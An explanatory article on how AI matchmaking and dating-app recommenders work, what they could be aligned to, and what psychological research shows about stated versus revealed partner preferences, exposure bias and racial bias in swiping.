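# Aligning AI matchmaking with users' long-term relationship outcomes

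## What AI matchmaking does and what it could be aligned to

AI matchmaking is the use of machine learning to choose which people a dating service introduces to each other. Apps such as Tinder, Hinge and Bumble do this whenever they pick the next profile to show a user. Newer services propose a single person, along with a restaurant and a time. Many couples now meet online. *Online Dating* (Finkel, Eastwick and colleagues, 2012), a review by five psychologists, cites a US survey in which 22% of the heterosexual couples who met between 2007 and 2009 had met online. Only meeting through friends was more common.

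An AI system is aligned, in the usual sense, when it pursues the goals of the people it serves. This is hard to define for matchmaking because many users want a lasting relationship, and nothing the system records in the first few weeks is a good measure of whether they will have one. Every introduction also involves a second user, whose goals may differ.

### How one introduction happens

A new user creates a profile with photographs, short written answers, and facts such as age, religion and whether they want children. They also set preferences for the people they would like to see. Hinge, which is owned by the industry's largest company, Match Group, says these preferences guide which profiles its recommendation system shows. Users can mark preferences as non-negotiable "dealbreakers", and two people see each other only if each meets the other's. It says the system also learns from behaviour.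 Every like and every match changes later suggestions, and when a user skips a profile quickly, the system may treat the person shown, and similar people, as a poor fit. In 2025 Hinge introduced a deep-learning system that estimates both whom a user might like and who might like that user back.

The predictions then have to be turned into a ranking. *Integrating Predictive Models into Two-Sided Recommendations* (Sekiya, Otani and colleagues, 2026) describes this step at CoupLink, a Japanese dating service with over 1.5 million cumulative users. On CoupLink, the first like usually comes from a man and the reply from a woman. For each pair, the platform predicts four probabilities: that he logs in, that he likes her if he logs in, that she logs in, and that she returns the like once she sees it. Their product is the chance of a mutual like if the platform shows her to him. With invented figures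 of 60%, 10%, 50% and 20%, the chance is 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.006, or six in a thousand. The recommender in use when the research began ranked the women for each man by this chance, which does not take into account how well the two would get on, and showed him a fixed number from the top.

If he likes her and she likes him back, they have a match, and the app lets them talk. Sekiya and colleagues call this a "date", although the two haven't met in person yet. Software often helps with the conversation too. Drafting messages and interpreting replies is the most common use of AI in dating, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Chatbots Hit The Dating Scene, Becoming The Lovelorn’s Modern-day Cyrano* (2026).

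Many matched pairs never meet, and figures on what happens after a match are rare. The founder of Marriage Pact, a matching service for university students that began at Stanford, told Fortune (2024) that about 30% of its matches meet in person and that one in nine of those date for a year or longer, which is roughly one match in thirty. These are the founder's own figures, and rates on swiping apps could be quite different because Marriage Pact's algorithm pairs people who have not already liked each other.

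Finkel and colleagues divide online dating into nine steps, from looking for a dating site to developing a relationship offline. The last two steps, the meeting and the relationship, take place away from the site. A platform has complete records of who liked and wrote to whom, but no record of how the date or any later relationship went unless a user reports back.

### Three possible targets

A matchmaking system could serve users' stated preferences, meaning what they say they want. It could serve their revealed preferences, which are inferred from choices such as their likes and messages. Or it could aim at the long-term outcome, meaning whether a relationship forms, lasts and is good for both people.

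In practice, a system optimises something it can count, which is called a proxy when it stands in for a goal that is hard to measure. The standard proxy in this industry is the mutual like, which Sekiya and colleagues call "only an intermediate outcome". A Hinge spokesperson told Bustle that the app's "most compatible" feature pairs members with the person they are most likely to have a great first date with. A great first date is a closer proxy for a lasting relationship than a like is, but people can have one with someone who turns out to be wrong for them, or have a dull first date with someone they later marry.

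Different alignment targets can lead to different matches for the same user. Suppose Carla, 34, tells the app that she wants a lasting relationship and children with a man who is tall, ambitious and lives nearby. Ben fits every item on her list. But she mostly likes men with striking photographs and very little text, and Idris has a similar profile. Paul is shorter than her filter allows and his photographs are poor, but he and Carla would be happy together for decades. A system that follows her stated preferences would show her Ben. One that learns from her likes would show her Idris, and her like would confirm its prediction. Only a system that could somehow forecast the relationship would show her Paul, and it would have to ignore her filter and her past behaviour to do so.

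*AI Dating App* (Song, 2026) reports on Erica Solberg, a San Diego user of Known, a new AI matchmaker. Known's interview favoured her first match, though Solberg said she might have swiped left on him on Hinge. They had a lot in common, but it ended after one meeting. Her second match led to four hours of talk and a second date. One user's experience cannot settle whether the swipe or the interview is the better guide, but it does show that people can share interests without wanting to meet again.

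### Why people are not films

Most recommender systems suggest items such as films, songs or products. A reciprocal recommender suggests people to people and needs interest on both sides. *Reciprocal Recommender Systems* (Palomares, Porcel and colleagues, 2020) surveys the research on these systems and explains how they differ from ordinary recommenders.

A dating recommendation, unlike a film recommendation, works only if the recommended person also wants the match, so the system has to predict each person's interest in the other and combine the two predictions. If it scores Carla's interest in a man at 0.9 and his interest in her at 0.1, the plain average is 0.5, the same as for a pair who both score 0.5. The harmonic mean, which many of these systems use, is only 0.18 for the first pair and still 0.5 for the second. The lower score makes sense because the man is unlikely to accept the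 match, however interested Carla is.

Matchmaking also differs from film recommendation because a person has time for only so many conversations, whereas a million people can watch the same film on the same evening. Sekiya and colleagues account for this limit on both sides of their model. They cap the number of profiles shown to each man, reasoning that people who see too many may discard them all. They also discount a woman's mutual likes when she has several at once, since each is then less likely to lead to anything deeper. A recommendation that would be excellent on its own can therefore be a poor one if the system has also made it to two hundred other people.

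Success also has a different effect in matchmaking than in film recommendation. Someone who enjoys a film comes back for another, and their rating improves the next suggestion. Two people who find each other may no longer be available to anyone else and, as Palomares and colleagues note, may no longer need the system. If they leave, the company loses two customers, and the learning algorithm often ends up with the least later data on its best introductions.

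### From questionnaires to AI matchmakers

Computer matching is older than the internet. In 1959, students in a Stanford mathematics course gave a questionnaire to 49 men and 49 women and programmed an IBM 650 to pair those whose answers differed least. The program made the closest pairs first, so the differences grew as the pool shrank, and the last few pairs were poorly matched. According to Finkel and colleagues, the project earned an A and led to one marriage, and several commercial services failed before matching moved to the web. Match, which launched in 1995, was essentially a search engine for personal advertisements. eHarmony followed in 2000 with a long questionnaire, a proprietary compatibility algorithm and a higher price. All of these services relied on what people said about themselves and the partner they wanted.

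Specialists doubted this approach early on. Around 1970, a university trustee offered $100,000 to start a non-profit computer dating service, and three leading relationship researchers met to design it. They gave up after reviewing the available matching questionnaires. One of them, George Levinger, wrote that they were not ready to promise clients better matches than the clients could find on their own.

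After Apple opened its App Store in 2008, smartphone apps such as Grindr, Zoosk and Badoo used a phone's location to show people nearby, typically with a photograph and a few basic facts. Tinder, launched in 2012, made swiping the usual way to respond, with right for yes and left for no. Users no longer had to fill in a long form, and the apps could learn from a huge number of quick decisions. An analyst quoted in Marketplace's *How dating apps hope to win users back* (2026) says the industry "was just based on giving users an abundance of swipes". Many users have tired of swiping, and the market's total revenue fell in 2025 for the first time.

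The AI matchmakers of 2025 and 2026 are a response to that fatigue. The best documented is Known, which two Stanford dropouts founded in San Francisco. Known says that users talk to an AI voice for about 26 minutes and then receive one introduction at a time. The AI analyses their hesitation, intonation and laughter as well as their words. Both people have 24 hours to accept an introduction. If both do, the app checks their calendars and books a restaurant. Song reports that each person pays $15 and that direct messaging opens only on the morning of the date. The company says the system learns "what actually works for you, not just what you said you wanted" from a short follow-up conversation after the date.

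Other companies have built variations on this. Ditto, which is only for college students, simulates 1,000 possible dates from detailed profiles before it proposes a partner, time and place, according to the trade publication Global Dating Insights. Axios' *AI wants to be your wingman* (2026) describes Amata, which arranges about 2,000 first dates a month and sells a $20 "date token" for each, and Joey, which interviews people by telephone instead of using an app. Established companies are also moving into AI matchmaking. Overtone, an AI dating service from Hinge's founder, began as a project inside Hinge, and Fortune (2025) reported that Match Group would lead its first funding round. Grindr now sells a $120-a-month tier that evaluates the compatibility of profiles and recommends dates.

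Users give these systems much richer answers in an interview than they would on a form, and in the follow-up conversation they report how the meeting went, which swiping apps mostly don't learn. That report covers only one evening, and the success figures that Known has published measure even earlier outcomes. The company says that 80% of introductions in early testing led to in-person dates, while SFist (2026) reported its later claim that about half of its matches result in users agreeing to a date. The two figures may not count quite the same thing, and neither measures how relationships turn out.

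### What "aligned" can mean here

Many users sign up hoping for a good long-term outcome, which is a good reason for a matchmaker to aim at it and treat what they say and choose as rough clues. But a system that overrides users' statements and choices needs a reliable forecast, and Finkel and colleagues think it unlikely that information from before two people meet can explain more than a very small part of how their relationship will go. Users also state limits on the lives they are willing to lead, as Carla does when she says she wants children. If a system introduced her to men who don't want children because its model predicted the couple would be content anyway, it would be making a decision that belongs to her.

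"Long-term" can also mislead. Duration is easy to count but is a poor goal by itself, because an unhappy thirty-year marriage would score higher than a good four-year relationship. Some users also do not want a long relationship. Known's interviewer asks about this directly. It asked Marie Lansley, a divorced 36-year-old in San Francisco, whether she was looking for something serious or more casual, and she said something serious (South China Morning Post, *No more swiping?*, 2026). Another user might want company for a summer, and steering that person towards people looking for a spouse would serve neither side. The target has to depend on what each user wants, which can change from one year to the next.

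Lansley's first match came with a written summary of why the two could be compatible. He was not her type, and she was not keen on paying to meet him. The system may have been wrong about them, or she may have passed over someone she would have come to like. There is no way to tell without a meeting, so a developer who wants to train on outcomes has none to use for any introduction that a user declines.

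The other complication is that a relationship has two outcomes, one for each person in it. Suppose Carla does meet Idris, and he wanted something casual all along. They see each other for three months. He remembers it fondly, but she feels she wasted her time. A platform that recorded only the length of the relationship, or only his rating, would count it as a success. Averaging their ratings would hide the problem, just as a plain average hides one-sided interest. A fully aligned matchmaker would make introductions that both people, by their own standards, are glad to have had when they look back. Checking this would mean asking each person separately, long after the first date.

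## What people say they want in a partner

When someone joins a dating service, the system has no likes or dates to learn from, so it must start from their stated preferences. Psychologists call the traits a person wants in a partner their "ideals". Services collect them through filters, questionnaires and, more recently, interviews with an AI.

### From an answer to a score

A filter treats a preference as a yes-or-no requirement. If Carla sets a minimum height of 180 cm, it excludes a man of 179 cm as well as a man of 150 cm. A questionnaire allows for degrees. Carla rates how much she wants each trait, the service scores each man on the same traits, and the software calculates how well the two lists match. It can multiply a man's score on each trait by her rating and add up the results. It can also measure the distance between him and the partner she described, or compute the correlation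 between the two lists, which is high when his strongest traits are the ones she wants most.

With an interview, a language model can first turn what Carla says into ratings of named traits, or into a long list of numbers, with similar answers producing similar lists. The software then compares lists as before.

All these scores are based on the assumption that Carla will like a man more if he has the traits she asked for. Psychologists have tested this assumption for only about 25 years, and they still disagree about the results, partly because a high score can be misleading.

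Suppose Carla rates her ideal partner on a scale from 1 to 11 and gives 9 for kindness, 7 for attractiveness and 5 for wealth. She then rates Omar, a man she knows, at 8, 5 and 5 on the same traits. The correlation between the two lists is +0.87, close to the maximum of 1, so Omar looks like an excellent match. But almost everyone wants a kind partner, and most people think the person they are interested in is kind. Suppose the average ideals in a large survey are 9, 6 and 6, and the average ratings of participants' partners are 7, 6 and 4. Subtracting these averages leaves only what is unusual about Carla's ideals and about Omar. Her ideals become 0, +1 and −1, because she cares more than most people about looks and less about money. His ratings become +1, −1 and +1, because he is kinder and richer than most partners but less attractive, and the correlation between the adjusted lists is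 −0.87.

Carla might still like Omar a great deal because he is unusually kind, but a matchmaker could have predicted that without asking her anything. Psychologists call the correlation the raw pattern metric before the subtraction and the corrected pattern metric after it.

### A test in 43 countries

*A Worldwide Test of the Predictive Validity of Ideal Partner Preference-Matching* (Eastwick, Sparks and colleagues, 2024) is the largest test so far of whether people like partners who match their ideals. It was a registered report, meaning reviewers approved the design and planned analysis before the team collected any data. This matters because earlier researchers used several measures that tend to give different answers, and few reported more than one.

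The team surveyed 10,358 people in 43 countries and 22 languages. Participants rated how desirable 35 traits were in an ideal partner, from "honest" and "sexy" to "religious" and "smells good". Those in a relationship then rated their partner on the same traits, and single people rated the person they most wanted to be with. Participants also answered six questions about how they felt about this person, such as whether they would turn to him or her first with a problem. The team then compared the ideal ratings with the ratings of the real person in four ways.

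The simplest test was whether, for each trait, people who wanted more of it had partners with more of it. They did, with a correlation that averaged 0.33 and was highest for religiousness, at 0.57. But this test does not include how much people like their partners, so it cannot show that a better fit makes them happier.

The raw pattern metric predicted liking with an effect of 0.37, meaning that a person whose partner fit one standard deviation better than average liked that partner 0.37 standard deviations more. With the corrected metric, the effect fell to 0.19. Eastwick and colleagues also measured how closely each partner resembled the average participant's ideal, which they call normative matching. When they put both measures into one equation, the normative effect was 0.34 and the corrected effect was 0.11. A partner's fit with what people in general want therefore predicted liking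 about three times as strongly as fit with what the particular person wants.

The level metric takes one trait at a time. If Carla wants a funny partner more than other people do, a partner's humour should raise her liking more than it raises theirs. The equation is

liking = b₀ + b₁ × ideal + b₂ × trait + b₃ × (ideal × trait),

and b₃ is the level metric. Across the 35 traits, b₂ averaged 0.27 and b₃ only 0.04. For someone with an average ideal, one more standard deviation of a typical trait goes with 0.27 standard deviations more liking. For someone whose ideal is a full standard deviation higher, the figure is 0.31. Detecting such a small difference reliably takes about 4,475 participants, far more than any earlier study had.

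The level metric was largest for religiousness, at 0.13, and close to zero for warmth and attractiveness. Few people want a cold partner, so a matchmaker learns almost nothing about Carla by asking whether she values warmth. Questions about religion or sociability are more useful because people's preferences for these traits differ.

All these figures probably overstate how well a dating service could match people by their stated preferences. Participants rated their partners' traits themselves, and someone in love may see what they hoped to see. The partners did not take part, and the researchers expect the effects to shrink if partners describe themselves, as people do in dating profiles. Even with the participants' own ratings, the researchers estimate that the corrected metric explains only 2–4% of compatibility, the part of one person's liking for another that neither person's general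 tendencies explain.

### Looks and money

The team used the same survey to rank the 35 traits by how desirable participants said they were, and again by how strongly each trait predicted participants' feelings about the person they had rated. The second ranking is a kind of revealed preference, although it comes from participants' feelings about someone they already know rather than from choices on an app. In this table, 1 is the most important trait and 35 the least.

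| Trait | Men, stated | Men, revealed | Women, stated | Women, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive | 9 | 7 | 18 | 8 |
| Nice body | 18 | 13 | 28 | 17 |
| Sexy | 17 | 6 | 23 | 5 |
| Ambitious | 25 | 22 | 22 | 24 |
| Financially secure | 25 | 24 | 17 | 25 |
| Good job | 27 | 20 | 18 | 21 |

Both sexes underrated the importance of looks, men by about 6 places on average and women by 13. Men also underrated earning potential by about 4 places, while women overrated it by about as much. Heterosexual men and women said they wanted clearly different things, especially when it came to money, but their feelings followed almost the same pattern. Attractiveness predicted liking with an effect of 0.46 for men and 0.45 for women, while the effects for earning potential were 0.27 and 0.28.

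A service that used women's stated preferences to predict whom they will like would therefore give a man's income too much weight. This does not mean the service should replace their answers with the revealed weights. A woman who ranks "financially secure" above "sexy" may be thinking about raising children, and how much she likes someone today does not show that she is wrong to value financial security for that purpose. Patience and emotional stability also ranked much higher as stated preferences than as revealed ones, and they may matter more in the tenth year of a relationship than in the first.

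### Before people meet

A matchmaker has to choose among strangers, which is harder than predicting how people feel about someone they already know. In *Sex Differences in Mate Preferences Revisited*, Eastwick and Finkel (2007) tested stated ideals among strangers by holding seven speed-dating events for 163 students at Northwestern University. One to two weeks beforehand, the students rated how important physical attractiveness, earning prospects and a pleasant personality were in an ideal partner, and how much each would matter in deciding whether to see a speed-date again. At the event, each student had 9 to 13 four-minute dates and rated each person immediately afterwards.

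Each student gave so many ratings that Eastwick and Finkel could work out how strongly each trait affected how much that student liked someone. Students who had asked for an attractive partner did not respond more strongly to attractiveness than other students did. Of 72 correlations between what students said and how they reacted, two were significantly positive and one was significantly negative. Chance alone would produce three or four significant results at the usual 5% threshold. The students' stated preferences were fairly consistent when the researchers asked again a month later, so they had not answered carelessly. With only 163 people, the study could rule out a strong link between stated preferences and reactions, but not one as weak as the worldwide survey later found.

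People may not know what attracts them. In experiments from the 1970s, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson found that people often gave plausible but wrong reasons for their judgements, even for simple ones such as which pair of stockings was best. Someone who fills in a dating questionnaire may similarly be describing what they think ought to attract them. They also fill it in calmly, and might react differently when they are attracted to someone.

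Eastwick and colleagues added a separate US sample that more closely resembles the situation a matchmaker faces. These 1,585 people stated their ideals and, about three and a half months later, rated a partner or the person they most desired. The corrected pattern metric had an effect of 0.24 among the 189 who had found a partner in the meantime and 0.01 among the 687 who were single both times.

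The researchers offer two possible explanations for the second result. Rejections over those months may have changed what the single people wanted, or single people may see someone they desire as matching their ideals only when they have just been reminded of those ideals. The second explanation would also account for the effect of 0.19 among single people in the main survey, who stated their ideals and rated the person in one sitting. The 0.01 result is worrying for dating services because they normally introduce people some time after the questionnaire. The result for new couples is more encouraging, but those couples had already chosen each other, and a service has to predict whom Carla will like before she chooses.

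### Thirteen years later

*Stability and Change of Individual Differences in Ideal Partner Preferences* (Driebe, Stern and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people's ideals change over time, which could explain why they predict so little. In 2019, 204 people who had taken part in a Berlin speed-dating study in 2006, when they were all single, rated the same 58 traits again.

People seem to have a lasting type, at least in what they say they want. The researchers grouped the traits into eight areas, such as warmth, status and humour. People who wanted more of something than others did in 2006 still tended to in 2019, with an average correlation of 0.42. Each person's ranking of the eight areas was steadier, with a correlation of 0.73, partly because most people put warmth near the top at any age. After a correction for what everyone wants, that correlation was 0.53.

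Ideals were less stable among people who had since had a child or planned to have one, with an average correlation of 0.32 for single areas, compared with 0.54 for the others. People were also poor at noticing changes in their own ideals. The correlation between perceived and actual change was only 0.20. On average, they wanted more status and resources in a partner than before, but believed that these now mattered less to them. A service with long-standing users would do better to repeat its questions every few years than to ask whether anything has changed.

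### The case that ideals guide choice

Other researchers think these tests understate how much ideals matter. In 1999, Garth Fletcher and colleagues proposed the ideal standards model, in which people constantly compare a partner with their ideals for warmth, attractiveness and status, and are happier when the gap is small. Supporters of the model argue that a speed-date is a poor test of it because looks are obvious within four minutes, but it can take months to find out whether someone is trustworthy. Ideals may therefore only start to matter later.

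To test whether people's stated ideals predict the partners they end up with, researchers need to record those ideals before a relationship starts. *Probing the predictive validity of ideal partner preferences for future partner traits* (Driebe, Stern and colleagues, 2023) describes three studies that did so over 5 to 27 months. In one, 258 of 763 single people found a partner, and their earlier ideals correlated modestly with how they described that partner. In another, the new partners described themselves, and the correlations were only about 0.15.

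Driebe and colleagues then extended the period to 13 years, with people from the same Berlin study. The 178 participants who had been in a relationship since 2006 described 322 relationships. Their earlier ideals correlated with the traits they saw in later partners. A closer match was associated with stronger commitment on every measure the researchers used, but the link between matching and relationship quality did not appear on the corrected pattern metric. The evidence linking matching to how long relationships lasted was mixed, and matching had little to do with who ended them.

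This study bears most directly on long-term outcomes, and it found that ideals played a small role at best. It also relied on people's memories, since most of the relationships had ended, on average about seven years earlier.

In *Contrasting Computational Models of Mate Preference Integration Across 45 Countries*, Conroy-Beam, Buss and colleagues (2019) offer another defense of ideals, arguing that people judge a partner as a whole, so testing one trait at a time misses how ideals work. They measure the distance between the ideal and the real partner. For Carla and Omar, the differences on the three traits are 1, 2 and 0, so the distance is √(1² + 2² + 0²), or about 2.2.

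In one study, 14,487 people described their ideal partner, themselves and any long-term partner they had. The researchers also simulated populations that chose partners according to eight different rules. In one, simulated people chose at random and then changed their ideals to fit whoever they had chosen. The real data looked most like a simulated population that chose partners whose traits were closest overall to their ideals. People with more desirable traits set higher standards and had partners closer to their ideals, as one would expect if they had more potential partners to choose from.

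But distance has the same weakness as the raw pattern metric. Omar is 2.2 away from Carla's ideal and only 1.7 away from the average person's ideal, so he scores well with her mainly because he would score well with anybody. In the worldwide survey, distance predicted liking almost as strongly as the raw pattern metric did, and Eastwick and colleagues think this is because both metrics combine general appeal with personal fit.

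According to *Best Practices for Testing the Predictive Validity of Ideal Partner Preference-Matching* (Eastwick, Finkel and Simpson), the preference-matching hypothesis concerns a person's ideals, a partner's traits, and how the person evaluates the partner. A correlation between ideals and traits leaves out the evaluation and can have other causes. *ideal partner preference faqs* (Eastwick and Finkel) lists several, including that people may live near the kind of partner they want. A religious person who meets her husband at church has a partner who matches her ideals, even if his faith had no effect on how much she liked him. People also change their ideals to suit a partner. *Predictive validity and adjustment of ideal partner preferences* (Gerlach, Arslan and colleagues, 2017) found that people lowered their ideals when a new partner fell short of them.

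Both sides can therefore be right about their own data. People may end up with partners who resemble their ideals, even if those ideals are a poor guide to which of several strangers they will like. Only the choice among strangers matters to a matchmaker. To find out whether fitting Carla's ideals causes her to like someone, researchers would have to decide at random whether to introduce her to people who fit them or people who do not, and none of these studies assigned introductions that way.

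The surveys also leave out people whom participants would have ruled out at once, because participants mostly rated someone they were already close to or attracted to. Li, Yong and colleagues argue in *Mate preferences do predict attraction and choices* that stated preferences matter in this initial filtering. Norman Li, who led the work, says in ASU News' *Do men and women really look for different things* that men and women differ mostly in the low-end qualities they want to avoid, and that speed-dating events for students and professionals may include few people with those qualities. His experiments found large differences between the sexes, but according to Eastwick and Finkel, they used only 8 people for participants to judge in the test of attractiveness and 24 in the test of earning potential.

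The weak results for single traits still don't justify ignoring Carla when she says she wants children. They are a better argument against strict cut-offs on traits that come in degrees, such as income. Carla would probably like a man who earns slightly less than her minimum about as much as one who just meets it.

### Whether a long interview does better

An AI interview like Known's has some advantages over a form. In the worldwide survey, ideals predicted liking better when the team combined all 35 traits than when it considered each one alone, and a conversation can cover many traits. It can focus on matters where people differ, such as religion or how sociable a partner should be. It can also ask Carla what she enjoyed about a former boyfriend instead of what she wants in principle. Devenport, Davis-McCabe and Winter (2023), in *A Critical Review of the Literature*, conclude that increasingly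 complex studies of trait preferences have had only limited success in predicting whom people choose. They recommend more qualitative research into how people choose, which is closer to an interview than to a rating scale.

But a longer conversation will not help if Carla does not know the answer. The speed-daters' predictions about the event were no better than their general ideals, so asking more specific questions does not solve the problem on its own. Her explanation of why she liked a former boyfriend could also be as unreliable as the explanations in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments.

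Even accurate answers to questions about traits may not reveal much. Each participant in the worldwide survey rated four people, so Eastwick and colleagues could estimate how much individuals differ in the weight they actually give to a trait. These differences accounted for about 3% of the variation in romantic feelings for a typical trait and no more than 5% for any trait. An interviewer who knew exactly how much Carla cares about humour would still know little about whether she will like one funny man more than another.

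Known's analysis of how users speak could reveal something that they cannot put into words. The research on ideals neither supports nor undermines this possibility, because it uses only what people say. The company's follow-up conversation after each date is more promising, since Carla has by then met the person, but the wording of the questions matters. According to Eastwick and Finkel, when researchers ask people how closely a partner matches their ideal for attractiveness, the answers correlate at about 0.90 with how attractive they find the partner. The question therefore mostly measures attractiveness rather than the match with an ideal. Asking Carla whether she wants to see the person again would be simpler and give the system more information.

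A proper test of an AI interview would have the system predict how much each user will like each of several people, then have the users meet all of them, including those with low scores. The predictions would have to beat a baseline that uses only how much other people like each person. Researchers have used machine learning to test long pre-date questionnaires in a similar way. Known's figures on accepted introductions and dates cannot replace such a test, because they could be just as high if the interview only helped the company find people almost everyone likes.

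## What swipes and messages reveal

A dating service can also learn users' revealed preferences from their likes, skips, messages and replies.

### From swipes to a predicted like

One of the simplest models that can learn from swipes is logistic regression. The software describes each pair of users by a list of numbers, x, called features. These might include the distance between the two people, whether they share a religion, and a score for the photograph. A second list, w, holds a weight for each feature, and the model calculates

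P(like) = sigmoid(w·x), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The product w·x multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid turns that sum into a probability between 0 and 1.

Suppose the app is deciding whether to show Idris to Carla. The sum starts at −2, because most people skip most profiles. His photograph is 1.5 standard deviations above average and adds 1.5, their shared religion adds 0.4, and the distance between them subtracts 0.3. The total is −0.4, which gives a 40% chance that she likes him. With an average photograph, his chance would be 13%.

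The weights come from past decisions. The software predicts a decision it already has on record and then corrects each weight according to the error:

new w = old w + η × (y − P) × x

Here y is 1 for a like and 0 for a skip, and η is a small number that scales the correction. If Carla likes Idris, the error is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The weight on photographs goes up, which raises the prediction for the next man with a striking picture. After many corrections, the weights settle near the values that make the recorded likes and skips most probable.

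In this formula, Carla's age would raise or lower the prediction for every man equally, so it could not affect which men the model predicts she prefers. The model needs features that combine the two people, such as their age difference. Decision trees can find such combinations on their own. CoupLink uses many small trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Sekiya and colleagues report that the company updates them daily from registration details and usage logs.

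CoupLink's model of men's likes has an AUC of 0.906, which means it gives a randomly chosen liked profile a higher probability than a randomly chosen skipped one about 91% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The AUC for predicting whether a woman returns a like is lower, at 0.800.

Photographs alone can predict mutual interest fairly well. In *Photos Are All You Need for Reciprocal Recommendation in Online Dating*, Neve and McConville (2021) trained a neural network to make this prediction from users' past reactions to pictures. Its F1 score, which penalises both false predictions of interest and missed cases, was 0.87 out of 1.

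These predictions of likes are good, but they may reveal less about individual taste than they seem to, because a model can predict likes well across a whole platform by learning which men send likes to almost everyone and which women get them from almost everyone.

### Users judge only the people they see

The app knows Carla's reactions only to men it has shown her. Paul is shorter than her filter allows, so the app never shows him to her, and the model can't learn from a like or a skip that she might enjoy his company.

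Filters hide a lot of people. *Happy Birthday?* (Otani, 2026) measured this at IBJ, a Japanese marriage service whose members pay substantial fees and work with a consultant. For a typical member, the full pool of active people of the opposite sex was about a third larger than the pool of those whose stated age range included that member.

The recommender can then narrow the choice further. Suppose Carla accepts men from 30 to 45, and her first few likes happen to go to men of 33 and 34. The model raises its predictions for men of that age, so the app shows her more of them. Most of her later likes go to them too, because they are most of what she sees. Warwick Business School describes this pattern on current apps, where users who say they are open to a wide age range may still see a narrower one because of their past swipes.

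This is exposure bias, and more data of the same kind will not remove it. A platform can reduce it by showing some profiles at random, though users will probably reject more of them. *It takes two to tango* analyses a Czech app that came fairly close to this in 2017. The app showed users whoever was nearest and, as far as the researchers know, used no other matching algorithm. The swipes still depended on where people lived, but not on predictions from earlier swipes.

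### Photographs and fast decisions

*The relative importance of looks, height, job, bio, intelligence, and homophily* (Witmer, Rosenbusch and Meral, 2025) reports an experiment on what drives a swipe. The researchers asked 445 dating app users in Germany to try what the users believed was a new app. Each user saw 12 sets of three profiles and could choose one person or nobody from each set. The researchers combined photographs, short biographies, jobs, heights and IQ scores at random, so any difference in how often profiles were chosen had to come from the profiles themselves.

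A profile with an average photograph and an average biography had about a 25% chance of being selected. A photograph one standard deviation better raised this to 43%, while an equally large improvement in the biography added only two percentage points. The results were very similar for men and women.

Biographies can have a small effect on average even if people read them. In earlier tests of the materials, differences between the photographs explained about a quarter of the variation in people's ratings, but differences between the biographies explained only 2–8%. People mostly disagreed about which biographies were good. A text that strongly appeals to a few readers and puts off others will have little average effect, although those few readers may be the people its author should meet. *What are you swiping for?* (Kurihara, 2025), based on 80 interviews with Tinder and Bumble users, also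 found that people assess texts and music taste as well as photographs, some of them more consciously than others.

A photograph has some bearing on what happens later. According to *Testing for individual differences in the effects of men's physical attractiveness*, attractiveness is a good predictor of decisions after speed-dates as well as of swipes. But a photograph leaves out a lot, even about looks. Morgan Sidari, who studies attraction, points out in PsyPost's *Speed dating study provides real world insight* that it is nearly impossible to guess a stranger's height from a photograph with a plain background.

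A swipe also depends on the swipes before it. In *A Rejection Mind-Set*, Pronk and Denissen (2020) ran three experiments in which single people aged 18 to 30 accepted or rejected a series of pictures. On average, the chance of acceptance fell by 27% from the first picture to the last. In one experiment, 158 participants judged each other and received the email addresses of anyone they matched with. Acceptance fell there too, and women's chance of a match fell by 70% over the session.

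The third experiment balanced the attractiveness of the pictures across blocks of ten, and acceptance fell significantly only among women. Participants became less satisfied with the pictures and more pessimistic about their own chances, which together accounted for the decline. The number of people someone had already rejected predicted the next rejection better than the number they had seen. Pronk and Denissen did not vary the number of rejections, so they could not establish that rejecting people causes more rejection.

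The order in which faces appear can also affect how people judge them. In *Love at second sight*, an experiment with 32 female students in Sydney, yes-or-no judgements of attractiveness shifted towards the judgement of the previous face. If Carla skips Ben when he is the fortieth man she sees in an evening, she might still have liked him had he appeared first. A platform can partly correct for this by including each profile's position in the sequence as a feature in its model, then comparing all profiles as if they had appeared in the same position.

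Some swiping has little to do with finding a partner. *Exploring the interplay between tinder use, general self-esteem, and sexual self-esteem* reports a survey of 1,476 current and former Tinder users. Passing the time scored 3.9 as a motive, and Tinder being an easy way to meet someone scored 4.0. About four in five had met a match in person, so people who swipe when they are bored may still go on dates. But in swipe data, a like from someone who is bored looks the same as a like from someone who hopes to marry.

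### Aiming above one's own popularity

Messages take more effort than swipes, but neither shows whom a person is likely to end up with. In *Aspirational pursuit of mates in online dating markets*, Bruch and Newman (2018) analysed a month of messages between heterosexual users of a popular dating site in New York, Boston, Chicago and Seattle. They ranked men and women by desirability with PageRank, an algorithm originally designed for web pages. It gives users high scores for receiving first messages from people who have high scores.

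On average, men wrote to women 26% further up the ranking than themselves, and women wrote to men 23% further up. Replies became less likely as the gap grew. When men wrote to women more desirable than themselves, the reply rate never rose above 21%.

Messaging people more desirable than oneself makes sense when a message takes a few minutes and a reply could lead to a relationship. But a model trained only on first messages would keep recommending people who are unlikely to answer. Replies are better evidence because they show interest on both sides. The desirability ranking is also an imperfect measure of demand because it is based on messages, and people can only message users they have come across on the site.

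A model may also learn mostly from a small number of very active people. *Marital Sorting on Pre-Marital Preferences for Household Behavior* (2026) reports that the median man on IBJ sent 55 applications, which are formal requests to meet, but the mean was 120 and the most active man sent 15,788. If every application counts equally, he has as much influence on the model as 287 typical men. A platform could limit this by giving each user the same total weight, but the model would then rely more on users with little data.

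### Group bias in likes

A person's chance of being liked differs by race. PsyPost's *New study indicates that potential partners experience a large penalty* reports that in four studies by William Chopik and David Johnson, White potential partners were 2.3 to 3.3 times as likely as Black ones to receive a right swipe. Bruch and Newman found a consistent ranking by ethnicity in all four cities, with Asian women and White men at the top.

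The preferences people show by swiping depend partly on the platform's interface. *Not Just a Preference* (Ma and Gajos, 2022) tested several designs of a simulated dating site on a total of 1,907 people. With the usual swipe design, participants who said that race did not matter to them still chose Black profiles less often. A design that showed each profile's answers to questions the participant cared about before the name and photograph significantly reduced the bias in this group. Asking people to reconsider their decision after seeing more information did not significantly reduce it.

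People's beliefs about who finds them attractive also appear to shape whom they find attractive. *Beliefs about desirability shape racial preferences in dating* (Dolan, 2025) describes research in which Asian and Black Americans tended to believe that they were more attractive to White Americans than to each other. An app that rarely introduces two groups to each other gives them few chances to discover that such beliefs are wrong.

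A model trained on biased likes repeats the bias, and ranking people by the model's predictions can make it much larger. Suppose women like men from one group 10% of the time and men from another group 9% of the time, and the model predicts exactly these rates. If an app shows each woman the 20 men with the highest predictions, all 20 will come from the first group, as long as it has enough men, even though the rates differ by only one percentage point.

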